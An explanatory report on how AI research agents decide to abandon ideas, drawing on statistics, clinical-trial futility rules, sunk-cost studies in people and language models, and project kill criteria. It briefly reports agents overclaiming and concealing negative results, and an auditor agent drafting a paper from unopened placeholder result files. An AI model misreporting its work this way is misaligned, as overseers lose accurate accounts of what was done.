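Fixing a faulty test can also confirm that the idea should be abandoned. In one of the August runs, the model Kimi K3 tried an optimizer called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, where lower is better and the existing method got about 3.31. Kimi then ran its SOAP code on a tiny problem with a known solution. After 400 steps, 79% of the initial error remained, compared with under 1% for a basic optimizer. The updates were almost at right angles to the direction they should have followed. Kimi found and fixed the fault, then repeated the full training.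 This much fairer test gave a loss of 3.57, still worse than the existing method, and Kimi again rejected SOAP.

### A good idea with the wrong settings

Even that rejection applied only to the settings Kimi had tried. In the May runs, agents often tested a new optimizer without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Prime Intellect names SOAP as one promising direction the agents may have dropped too soon for this reason. In a later round, both agents' best recipes used SOAP on part of the network.

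A new method starts at a disadvantage because people have already tuned the old one, and stopping early can add to that disadvantage. In the May runs, one agent, Codex, sometimes stopped training before the learning rate had finished decaying. Like successive halving, this risks rejecting methods that improve slowly.

Settings also interact, so a negative result may no longer hold after other settings change. Prime Intellect reports that the stronger models in August retested rejected ideas after changing the rest of the recipe. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already tuned. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made results worse individually but better together. An agent that drops an idea should therefore record the settings it tested the idea with, as well as the result.

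### Experiments too small to find the effect

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose that, in the arithmetic project, the one-point variation between trainings is a standard deviation and the laboratory knows the average score for random order precisely. To limit false alarms to 5%, the agent should accept a new ordering only if it scores at least 1.6 points above that average.

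An ordering that is truly better by two points will pass this test 64% of the time, but one that is better by one point will pass only 26% of the time. Failing the test is very weak evidence against a one-point gain, and would lower a 50% probability of such a gain only to 44%. Averaging six training runs would detect a one-point gain 79% of the time, but would take 120 GPU-hours.

Agents do run tests that are too small. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, lists running very few samples among the reasons they miss one. In the speedrun, Prime Intellect saw weaker models reject whole families of ideas after a training run on one seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Stronger models used three seeds for borderline results and eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it.

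Some agents got more statistical power from the same compute by comparing the old and new recipes on a shared seed. They had noticed that two training runs with the same recipe differ much less when they also share a seed, so this comparison cancels much of the noise. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, for example, one shared-seed pair is as informative as ten pairs with different seeds. This would help less in the arithmetic project, where the agent is changing the order of the examples.

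### Stopping a test before it ends

A large test can end early if it is run as a sequential test, in which the researcher checks partial results and stops if they cross a boundary set in advance. These checks must be planned from the start because adding early stopping to a trial designed for a single analysis generally changes both its false-alarm rate and its power, according to the documentation for the statistics package grpseq.

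Clinical trials often include a futility rule, which ends the trial when success has become unlikely. Many of these rules use conditional power, the probability of a significant result at the end given the data so far and an assumed true effect. Penn State's *Futility Assessment with Conditional Power; Adaptive Designs* illustrates this with a plan to toss a coin 500 times and call it biased if at least 272 tosses are heads. After 400 tosses there are 200 heads, so the last 100 would have to include at least 72. Even if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the chance of that is 0.7%, so there is little reason to continue.

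A futility boundary can also be a simple cut-off. *Futility analyses* (Rufibach, 2024) describes a trial that ends after 380 events, such as deaths or relapses, and is designed to detect a hazard ratio of 0.75. The hazard ratio is the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it. After 114 events, the researchers stop the trial if the ratio is above 1, meaning that patients on the drug are doing worse. If the drug has no effect, the trial has a 50% chance of stopping at that point, which reduces the expected number of events by 35%, from 380 to 247.

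The rule reduces the trial's power by only about two percentage points. By a standard approximation, a trial of an effective drug would cross the line about 6% of the time, but most of those trials would have failed at the final analysis anyway.

The arithmetic project could use a similar rule. The agent would plan six training runs with its new order and stop after two if their average score was below the random-order score. If order makes no difference, the rule saves a third of the compute on average. If the true gain is one point, the chance of detecting it falls from 79% to about 76%.

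A stricter boundary stops more failing trials, but also some that would have succeeded. *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials* applied several boundaries to completed trials. With 60% of patients in, stopping below 30% conditional power would have ended three of 19 unsuccessful trials and none of the six successful ones. A 40% boundary would have ended seven of the unsuccessful trials and one of the successful ones.

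Futility calculations also assume that future data will resemble the data already collected. In March 2019 the drug company Biogen ended two trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because a futility analysis predicted failure. Six months later, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*, the company announced that the prediction was wrong and that the high-dose group in one trial had met its main goal. The analysis had pooled both trials, as *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* notes, and pooling can hide a difference between them.

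It remains unclear whether stopping was a mistake. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space* shows that reviewers at the US drug regulator disagreed. The clinical review called the effect "robust", but the statistical review doubted that the trial was positive. An agent can avoid one version of this problem by never averaging results from before and after a bug fix.

Some trials stopped for futility provide no evidence against the idea they tested. In *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility*, Ellenberg and Shaw give the example of ACTIV-4b, a trial of anti-clotting drugs for people with Covid-19 that was stopped because too few patients had the events the trial measured. A research agent that tests a proposed improvement on a benchmark every method already passes is in the same situation, and should drop the benchmark but keep the idea.

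### Do agents give up after one negative result?

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes giving up after one failure as a general weakness of current language models. Agon is a research system in which models act as scientist, coder and auditor, and its developers have run it for thousands of rounds in more than ten fields. They write that when a first experiment gives a negative result, the system concludes that the idea is infeasible and stops. They argue that a human researcher knows first experiments almost never work and suspects a bug.

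The argument is sound if its premise is true. If nine in ten first implementations are broken, a first failure should lower the probability that the idea works only from 0.5 to 0.48. But Sun and colleagues assert the pattern without counting the first failures, the ideas dropped after them, or the dropped ideas that later worked. Their classification is also inconsistent. One table lists premature abandonment as visible to the system and fixable by a review loop, while another lists it as invisible and not currently addressed. They also describe the opposite fault, in which the system keeps training with the same data and algorithm despite mediocre results.

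Their case studies are more specific, though Agon wrote the appendices that contain them. In a biology project, one method for analysing single-cell data seemed to fail completely on an important dataset. The system had prepared the datasets differently, and once the preparation was consistent, the method was among the strongest. In the same project, a wrong constant in a statistical power formula made datasets look large enough when they were not. In a robotics project, no agent had investigated success rates of zero in 19 sets of evaluations.

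Independent counts give little reason to think that quitting after one failure is the main problem. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examines agents' work on 100 research tasks and finds overclaiming with concealed negative results in 78.1% of its analyses. In one broad group of failures, 62% concerned judging results and only 11% concerned changing the plan. That 11% covers stopping early, sticking to a failed approach and narrow local optimisation, so it gives no separate rate for premature abandonment.

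### What to check before dropping a line

An agent can test for most of these faults before it abandons a line of inquiry. The compute estimates below assume 20 GPU-hours per training in the arithmetic project and 1.4 in the speedrun. The speedrun figure comes from the May runs, which used about 14,000 GPU-hours for 10,000 trainings.

| Check | What it can reveal | GPU-hours, arithmetic project | GPU-hours, speedrun |
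|---|---|---|---|
| Open the logs and result files | A crash or missing data | 0 | 0 |
| Calculate the power | A test too small to find the gain | 0 | 0 |
| Run the code on a tiny case with a known answer | A bug | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Train with two other learning rates | Poor tuning | 40 | 3 |
| Repeat on more seeds | Bad luck | 20 to 100 | 3 to 10 |
| Test another version of the idea | A flaw in one version only | 80 | 1.4 or more |

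The quick checks are easy to skip. In Agon's robotics project, the auditor confirmed that more than thirty result files existed but didn't open any. All of them contained placeholders, and the system then drafted a paper. Sun and colleagues also report that the system would submit a five-hour job and not look at it until five hours had passed, even if it had crashed in the first five seconds.

After the checks that need no GPU time, the agent should usually run the check with the highest chance of finding the fault per GPU-hour. A one-hour check with a 30% chance should come before a 40-hour check with a 50% chance. The order also depends on the size of the gain the laboratory wants to detect. If that is two points, one more training run raises the power to 88%, so the agent has no reason to do six.

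*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system that automates part of this diagnosis. SAGE sends any run that produced no measurements straight to code repair. For other failures, a language model proposes three to five explanations, each with evidence from the run, and a second, sceptical model scores them. SAGE then chooses its response by a fixed rule, which allows it to discard the hypothesis only if the flaw is fatal.

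SAGE obtained measurements on 11 of 12 topics, compared with five for a version that wrote a single free-form reflection after each failure. This is good evidence that SAGE repairs broken experiments, but an experiment can produce measurements even if SAGE misdiagnosed the failure. Redesigning an experiment may be harder than repairing one. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could debug code and manage GPUs, but could not find creative ways around flaws in their research design.

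An agent also has to stop checking at some point, because it can always imagine one more bug. In the example where the idea starts with an even chance of being good, two failed tests with code known to work leave a 4% chance that it is. If a success would save 600 GPU-hours and a good idea passes 80% of the time, another test is worth at most 0.04 × 0.8 × 600, or about 19 GPU-hours. One training run in the arithmetic project takes 20 GPU-hours, so the agent should drop the idea.

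## Do sunk costs keep people and language models on failing projects?

The calculation for dropping an idea leaves out the time and compute already used on it, but people often let these influence them anyway. One form of this, which psychologists call escalation of commitment, is putting more into a failing course of action because of one's earlier part in it. Language models learn from human writing and might have picked up the same habit. A model usually gives the right answer when researchers describe a failing project and ask what to do, but it is more likely to carry on when it is itself in the middle of a failing search.

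### Experiments with people

In the classic experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play the finance executive of a company with falling profits. Half chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while the other half learned that an earlier executive had chosen. The students then read that the chosen division had done well or badly over the next five years, and split another $20 million between the two.

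Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it $13.1 million on average, more than any other group gave. When someone else had chosen the failing division, students gave it $8.9 million. When the division did well, the gap between students who had chosen it and those who hadn't was under $1 million.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, studied the effect of past spending rather than responsibility. They gave random discounts to some season-ticket buyers at a university theatre. Buyers who paid the full $15 went to 4.1 of the first five plays on average, compared with about 3.3 for those who paid $13 or $8. Attendance did not clearly differ between the groups in the second half of the season.

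In one written scenario, an airline company had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar could not detect, and then a rival launched a better one. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the last $1 million to finish the plane. Another 60 people considered spending $1 million on such a plane with nothing already invested, and only 10 agreed.

That difference of 69 percentage points probably overstates the effect of the money, because the first group's plane was also nearly finished. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied spending and completion separately, and found that people's willingness to continue depended on how complete the project was. Being close to the end can be a good reason to go on, as it was in the ten-stage project.

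Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled several decades of research on escalation, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project, in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. They found that sunk costs and personal responsibility were both associated with more escalation. Features of the project and the organisation were too, such as a recent run of good results or a manager whose interests differ from the owner's. A manager who stays with a failing project may therefore be making a reasoning error or sensibly pursuing their own interests.

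### Can past spending be a good reason to continue?

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that reacting to past spending is often rational because the spending can provide information about the chance of success, affect a person's reputation, or leave too little money or time to start anything else.

A numerical example illustrates the argument from information. Suppose a bug has an even chance of being in one of ten files, each equally likely to contain it. Reading a file takes an hour, and finding the bug is worth 15 hours. At the start, the next file has a 5% chance of containing the bug, and a full search would lose 15 minutes on average. After five files without the bug, the next one has a 6.7% chance, and finishing the search would gain 40 minutes on average. The search is now worth finishing, even though it wasn't worth starting, because there are fewer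 places left to look. In the good-or-hopeless model, by contrast, every failure lowers the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

A reputation for dropping projects can affect whether other people will work with someone. The philosopher Robert Nozick added that people can use their dislike of waste to commit themselves to a plan. A person who expects to feel lazy on the night of a concert can buy the ticket in advance, knowing that they will hate to waste it.

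The information argument cannot explain much of Staw's result, because students with the same division read the same figures whether they had chosen it or not. Students may have preferred the division they chose, but that preference should also have shown when the division did well, and in that case the gap between choosers and non-choosers was small. The reputation argument is harder to rule out, because some students may have wanted to look consistent. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) points out that Staw's students wrote their names on every page of the case materials, which was meant to make them feel responsible.

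In the theatre experiment, the discounts were random, so the price was no guide to the quality of the plays, and few people would have known what anyone else had paid. A difference of $2 could hardly have changed what else a buyer could afford. Self-commitment is a better explanation, since a more expensive ticket may commit its owner more strongly to going, but this is a benefit only if the owner would otherwise have stayed at home and regretted it.

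All of these reasons concern the future, so an agent can include them in its estimates of the chance of success, the value of success and the remaining budget, and still ignore the amount already spent.

### Language models in written scenarios

Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in the first of four studies, which had 6,500 trials in total. The table compares the model's average allocations with those of Staw's students.

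| Given to the division funded first, out of $20 million | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, bad results | 13.1 | 4.7 |
| Inherited choice, bad results | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| Own choice, good results | 9.2 | 14.4 |
| Inherited choice, good results | 8.4 | 14.2 |

The model moved money towards whichever division was doing well. It gave its own failing division about half a million dollars less than a failing one it had inherited, so responsibility had a small effect, in the opposite direction from its effect on the students.

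In the second study, o4-mini advised an executive who had already picked a division. When the division was failing and the executive wanted to reinvest in it, the model never agreed in 500 trials. But it agreed to move the money elsewhere in only 12.6% of trials. The model didn't escalate, but rejecting both plans isn't useful advice about stopping.

In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing division before deciding. They escalated in 99.2% of trials when they were equals and in 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. This could matter for systems in which several agents discuss a research plan, but the reported numbers are hard to trust. The results table also gives 46.2% and 99.2% as the average share of money that went to the consumer division. The two groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be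 about 73%, but the table gives 48.7%. The study had no condition in which the division had done well, or in which one copy decided alone under the same rules.

In the fourth study, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years. The executive held stock options tied to the division, feared losing their job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and it gave at least 60% in nearly every trial. Barkett and colleagues interpret this as escalation under pressure. But the options gave the executive a financial reason to support the division, and the prompt asked the model to think like a leader concerned with sunk costs, reputation and legacy. Because the study had no comparison version without these pressures, the result mainly shows that o4-mini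 can play a conflicted executive.

Other scenario tests have found little or no sunk-cost effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) compared how models treat their own past decisions and other people's. On a scale where 1 is the strongest bias, GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation. On a test for status quo bias, the 20 models preferred change on average.

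The clearest null result comes from *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), which tested gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The model read about a project with poor prospects, with or without a sentence about earlier investment, and decided whether to continue. The 12 conditions, with 160 responses each, varied whether the project was invented or from a textbook, whether the prompt named the experiment, and whether the model was given an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one, or none. The sentence about earlier investment did not change the rate of continuing in nine conditions and changed it by less than two percentage points in the other three. Bose puts the usual effect in people at about 35 points.

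This is good evidence that mentioning past spending does not mislead gpt-oss-120B when the rest of the problem is clear. But the prompts also stated that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective. Working that out is usually the hard part for an agent, so the test shows only that the model can stick to a conclusion it has been given.

### Games and searches in which models persist

Models can behave quite differently when they have to act over many steps. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave models a game that other researchers had designed to study persistence in people. The player earns a point for each net filled with crabs, octopuses or fish. Each round, the player is offered some amount of each animal and picks one. Picking the same animal again adds to the net, while switching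 empties it and starts refilling it with the new animal. The amounts offered change gradually and sometimes jump, so giving up a half-full net can earn more points.

A half-full net is a real reason to continue, so the researchers calculated how much better switching would be after accounting for the lost progress. They then estimated each player's "indifference point", the advantage of switching at which the player was equally likely to stay or switch. It would be zero for a perfect player, positive for one who stays too long, and negative for one who switches too soon.

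| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

GPT-5 persisted more than people did and filled about two fewer nets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each, so the researchers could not calculate an indifference point for it. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched too readily and filled barely half as many nets as people. Some of that shortfall came from poor choices after switching, but it shows that correcting persistence can easily make a model switch too readily.

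GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort, and all of these models are now more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. But they show that persistence varies widely between models, and that a model that answers written scenarios well may still have poor timing in a game.

In the same paper's main experiment, players chose which of six potions to brew and had to discover the recipes by trial and error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as in the previous round 93% of the time, compared with 54% for people, although only 7% of its attempts succeeded. The potion it chose most often was always the first on the list, so it may have been defaulting to the first option. That can't explain its behaviour in the net game, where the order of the animals changed every round.

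Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested newer models on a task closer to research work. They built small collections of documents about fictional people and places, so models could not answer from memory. To answer a question, an agent had to link four facts, using up to 12 searches and page openings. Before the agent began, the researchers inserted a record of ten earlier steps. In one version these steps pursued a dead end, and in the other they were neutral, with the same structure and length. The researchers then checked whether the agent ever ran a search that returned mostly documents from the productive approach.

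Eight of the nine models found the productive approach every time after a neutral record. All but MiniMax M2.5 found it less often after a dead end. The drop was 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next, 17.4 for GLM-5, 15 for Claude Opus 5 and between 3.6 and 8 for the other five. The two records were equally long, so context length cannot explain the difference. Most of the stronger models still recovered in more than nine cases out of ten, so they can usually overcome this tendency, but a research agent makes such choices hundreds of times in one project.

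Staw's theory suggests that agents should do worse when they believe the failed work is their own. In his experiment, participants who had made the original choice gave a failing division over $4 million more than those who had not. Xiao and Yu tested the theory on language models by describing the same record either as the agent's own work or as someone else's, and detected no difference in any model. Self-justification therefore does not seem to explain why these models stayed on a dead end.

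A wrong hypothesis from the user did more damage to some models. In a related test, Xiao and Yu found that suggesting a wrong answer reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points, mainly because it searched in places where the evidence against that answer didn't appear. GLM-5 retrieved the opposing evidence as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 21 points. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were unaffected. Telling agents to look for evidence against their hypothesis didn't reliably help. In some cases the instruction made agents open more of the opposing documents, but their accuracy still fell.

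### How an agent's own transcript holds it back

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, studied a decision that search agents constantly face after a search returns a list of short summaries. An agent should open a page if the summaries look relevant and try a different search if they are useless. The researchers noticed that agents often opened pages from useless results, and called this inertia bias.

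The test uses real Google results and includes only cases in which three human annotators independently agreed on the right decision. The results were useless in 245 cases and worth opening in 209. Each model received every case in two forms, one with a transcript that showed the model itself running the search and one with the same results presented as reference material from outside. The test also included a third form, an isolated filter, which gives a model only the task, the query and the results.

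| Model | Useless results rejected: own search | Outside material | Isolated filter | Useful results opened: own search | Outside material | Isolated filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 25% | 72% | 100% | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% | 87% | 98% | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-max | 26% | 41% | 51% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% | 46% | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 87% | 76% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
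| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 82% | 80% | 95% | 92% | 93% |

Every model rejected more useless results when they came from outside. Part of this was a general shift towards searching again, because every model also opened fewer of the useful results. But the gains were larger than the losses. GPT-4.1, for example, rejected useless results 39 percentage points more often and opened useful ones 12 points less often.

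Zhang and colleagues conclude that models lose objectivity about actions they own, while Xiao and Yu found that ownership made no detectable difference. The two teams changed different things, so their results may not conflict. Xiao and Yu kept the format of the transcript and changed only the description of who had done the work. Zhang and colleagues changed the format so that the search no longer appeared as a step the model had taken. The most likely explanation for both results is that models tend to continue a pattern of actions in their transcript, regardless of whose actions they are. A direct test would have to vary the format and the description separately on the same task.

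Inertia also wasted effort in complete research tasks. The team examined an agent based on GPT-4.1 by hand and judged that it pursued a wrong direction after 24% of its searches because it failed to recognise useless results. This led to a wrong conclusion in 13.5% of the subtasks.

Their main remedy puts the isolated filter inside a working agent, so that the model judging the results isn't given the history that led to them. A second component checks the final answer by extracting each step of the argument and testing it separately. On GAIA, a set of general research questions, an agent with both parts got 61.8% right with GPT-4o. Without the filter it got 59.4%, and without the answer check 57.0%. The complete agent also used a third fewer tokens than the system it was based on. The filter sometimes discarded pages, such as a company's annual report, whose summaries looked irrelevant but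 whose text contained the answer. A research agent that made the same mistake would abandon a line of inquiry too early.

The team also trained a small model, NIS-8B, to make this decision better, rewarding it for the right choice immediately after each search. The trained model rejected 67% of useless results from its own searches and 69% of those from outside, so almost no gap remained. However, some of its training examples were made the same way as the test, and the team has not shown that the improvement carries over to decisions about experiments or code.

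Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked inside the model for the cause of such repetition. Language models readily pick up patterns from a few examples, and an agent's own earlier replies look just like examples. The researchers measured attention, which determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next. While writing a reply, a model attended unusually strongly to the same position in its previous replies, as if copying from a template, and this effect grew as the transcript got longer. The evidence is a correlation, so it does not prove that the attention pattern causes the repetition.

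The model Qwen3-8B performed much better when old text was removed from its history. Across eight games and simulated tasks, it averaged 54.4 with its full history and 68.9 when the software cut the history back to the latest round every time it reached 12 rounds. In a maze, where going in circles leads to failure, its score rose from 39 to 83. Summarising the deleted text worked no better on average than deleting it without a summary, which suggests that much of the benefit came from removing the old text.

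The researchers then trained the model to avoid this habit. At each step, they generated one action using the full history and another using only recent rounds, and taught the model to prefer the second. This doesn't require knowing which action was better. The training raised the score with cut histories to 72.5, but the same training added less than a point for Llama 3.1 8B.

Removing an agent's history to curb persistence can also make it perform worse. GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history on household tasks (62.0 to 54.5) and online shopping (45.5 to 39.8). In a test on hard web research questions, Wan and colleagues deleted everything except a written summary, and the agent stopped searching too soon. It answered before reaching its step limit in 64% of cases, roughly twice as often as when it also kept its last six rounds, but only 37% of those early answers were right, compared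 with 63% when it kept those rounds.

A research agent without a record of its failures may repeat them. BRED's controller did slightly better with the full record, but that record was only a short log of attempts and scores. An agent can probably keep its results and discard most of the conversation that produced them.

### Why the right answer may not change behaviour

The gap between scenarios and behaviour may exist because models recognise the famous tests. Staw's case and the advice to ignore sunk costs appear in many textbooks. Bose found an example of this with Solomon Asch's classic experiment, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but when the prompt named the experiment, it gave the group's wrong answer in 83.3% of trials, sometimes after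 writing down the correct one.

Recognizing Staw's experiment could therefore explain o4-mini's sensible allocations, because Barkett and colleagues reused his two divisions and even the dates in his story. Recognition is a weaker explanation for Bose's own sunk-cost result, because gpt-oss-120B gave the same answers about invented projects with or without the name of the experiment. The model may still have learned the general lesson about sunk costs from textbooks, but it did not need a familiar story to apply it.

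The evidence better supports the explanation that models persist because they imitate their transcripts. A written scenario contains no earlier actions for the model to continue, whereas an agent's transcript may contain hundreds. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues, changing or deleting the record of earlier actions changed what the models did next. The dead-end experiment also fits this explanation, because a record of neutral steps contains no failing approach for the model to imitate.

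But imitation may not explain everything. In the potion game, Molinaro and colleagues cut the visible history to as few as 12 of the 188 rounds, and the models' choice of goals hardly changed. Twelve rounds may still be enough to establish a pattern for the models to imitate, or the models may have had a preference that didn't depend on their history.

A model may also settle on an approach before it has a long transcript to imitate. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the model's internal states across runs. When the states were similar at the fourth step, the runs tended to vary less in length. Most of this link disappeared after they accounted for how similar the documents were across runs, and there was no link on the hard questions. Consistently wrong runs looked much like consistently right ones, so the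 measure shows that an agent has settled, but not that it settled too early. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy did not improve its accuracy.

A model may know that an action is better and still not take it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied models that navigated simple grids described in text. They estimated what the models believed about their surroundings, partly by asking them and partly by reading their internal states. The models often represented their situation and the value of their options more reliably than their moves suggested. An agent that can explain why a search is hopeless and then continues it would fit this pattern, though the researchers caution that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

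The remaining explanation is that an agent in the middle of a project may not be considering any alternative. A scenario usually provides one, such as the other division or the option to abandon. Northcraft and Neale (1986) found that spelling out what else the money could do made people less willing to continue with a failing project. In the arithmetic project, a scenario would include the option of cleaning the training data instead. The real agent would have to think of that itself, while its transcript contained only attempts to reorder the problems.

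None of these experiments on models isolates the effect of a missing alternative. That cannot have been why GPT-5 persisted in the net game, because every round listed the alternatives. In the search experiment, the models had to think of a new approach themselves, and nearly all of them did so after a neutral record. The dead end may have made the alternative harder to think of or made the models less willing to try it. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the experiment with the productive approach listed in the prompt. If agents then switched as often after a dead end as after a neutral record, they would mainly need help generating alternatives. If they still persisted, listing alternatives would not be enough, and a fresh context would be the more promising remedy.

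## How do research organisations decide which projects to kill?

Companies and funding agencies have struggled with failing projects for much longer than AI laboratories have. Before a project starts, many of them decide when to review it, who will review it and what result would end it, so that they don't have to rely on the people running the project to notice that it should end.

### Stage gates and kill criteria

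Many research organisations use the stage-gate process, which the management researcher Robert Cooper popularised in the 1980s. It divides a project into stages of rising cost, with a decision, called a gate, before each new stage about whether to continue. Drug development has the same structure. Phase I trials check a drug's safety in a small group of people, phase II trials look for a benefit in patients, and phase III trials test that benefit in much larger groups.

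Before a stage begins, the team and its managers write down what the stage must deliver, by when and at what cost, along with any kill criteria, the conditions under which the organisation will stop the project. At the end of the stage, the managers who control the budget compare the results with these targets and criteria. They can then fund the next stage, end the project, put it on hold, or have the team redo part of the work.

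A review gate is useful only if someone is willing to stop projects there. Cooper compared many corporate projects to express trains that slow down at stations but are never meant to stop. RCA's SelectaVision videodisc player is a well-known example of a project that continued too long. Royer, in *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill*, recounts that some experts considered the technology obsolete when RCA built its first prototype in 1970. Seven years later, every competitor had abandoned videodisc research, but RCA kept funding its own.

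The people who understand a project best often have the most reason to judge it leniently. According to the GAO, the US government's auditor, the US Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which funds large energy projects in phases, added independent assessments at key points to reduce organisational bias.

The wording of a criterion matters as much as the choice of judge. Suppose the laboratory in the arithmetic project had written this criterion before giving the agent its 200 GPU-hours: "Drop the idea if sorting by digit count does not look promising after a reasonable number of trainings." This would be a bad criterion because the agent could call 71.4% promising and three trainings too few, so no result would force it to stop.

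Under a good criterion, the agent would check the sorting program on a small set of problems, then do four full training runs. If their average score, calculated by the laboratory's own script, is below 72%, the agent would drop digit count as a measure of difficulty and ask the laboratory how to use the remaining 120 GPU-hours.

The 72% threshold is based on the noise in the results. Random order averages 71%, and single training runs vary by about a point, so an average of four varies by about half a point. An ordering with a true gain of two points would miss the threshold only 2% of the time, and a useless ordering would reach it also 2% of the time. An ordering with a one-point gain would pass half the time, which is acceptable because the laboratory wanted two points. Missing the threshold would end only the digit-count version, so the agent could still propose other ways of ranking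 the problems.

### X and the hardest part first

X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative technology, asks teams to agree on "kill metrics" when a project starts. Hannun (2016), in *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel*, describes how this worked in Foghorn, a project to make carbon-neutral fuel from seawater.

Foghorn's technology worked, so the project would have continued if making fuel had been the only criterion. The team instead required that it be able to produce the equivalent of a gallon of gasoline for $5 within five years. It calculated that figure by subtracting $3 for distribution, marketing and profit from $8, a competitive pump price in the most expensive markets. About half the team's work was estimating costs, with help from an engineer who had modelled oil refineries. Hannun ended the project after two years, when the estimates showed that the team could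 not meet the $5 target.

Even with a number, the team needed judgment, because the criterion concerned a future cost that they had to forecast. Hannun found it unexpectedly hard to tell when a flaw was fatal, because a breakthrough might always be close. Foghorn is also a single case, described by its own leader. Malik (2025) reports in *CEO of Alphabet’s X, Astro Teller, on what makes a moonshot* that Teller, X's chief, puts its hit rate at 2%, but we can't tell from that figure how many of the other projects X was right to end.

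X also tells teams to work on the hardest part first. Teller's example is a project to train a monkey to stand on a pedestal and recite Shakespeare. Building the pedestal is wasted work if nobody can train the monkey, even though it feels like progress.

Starting with the part of a project most likely to fail can lower the expected cost. Suppose a project has two parts that each cost 10, and both must work. The hard part has a 20% chance of success and the easy part has a 90% chance. A team that starts with the hard part pays for the easy one only if the hard part succeeds, so its expected cost is 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12. Starting with the easy part gives an expected cost of 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. The chance of overall success is 18% either way.

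The advice to start with the hard part fails when that part is much more expensive than the easy part. If the hard part costs 100 and the easy part costs 5, the expected cost is 101 when the team starts with the hard part and 95 when it starts with the easy part. The team should start with whichever part has the highest chance of failure per unit of cost. The same rule applies to checks for bugs.

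### Why drug companies find it hard to stop

Late failures in drug development are expensive. *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2004) puts the cost of a drug in clinical trials at about $30,000 a day, or about $11 million a year. A Novartis executive quoted in the article thought companies always kept products about a year too long.

Many companies have tried "quick-kill" strategies, which move the decision to stop a project to an earlier, cheaper stage. *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) examines why these strategies are difficult to put into practice. One obstacle is the use of targets. If a company rewards teams for the number of drugs they move into the next phase, teams will find ways to make weak drugs qualify. In a separate article that year, Lendrem and colleagues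 used the term "progression-seeking bias" for the tendency to push a drug forward despite unfavourable evidence.

Peck and colleagues recommend that companies calculate what else they could do with a project's money and present ending the project as freeing those resources. They also want staff to learn how their early decisions turned out. A drug that passes a weak phase II trial may not fail until years later, when the people who approved it have moved to other work. Without that feedback, they can repeat the same mistake throughout their careers. Peck and colleagues also recommend preparing shareholders, since financial markets may treat a cancelled drug as bad news even when cancelling it was right.

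*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) provides evidence that a company's alternatives affect its decisions about which projects to kill. The study covered 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Small companies that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established companies to move a drug from phase I to phase II. Their phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach phase III or win approval. The pattern was stronger among small companies with large cash reserves.

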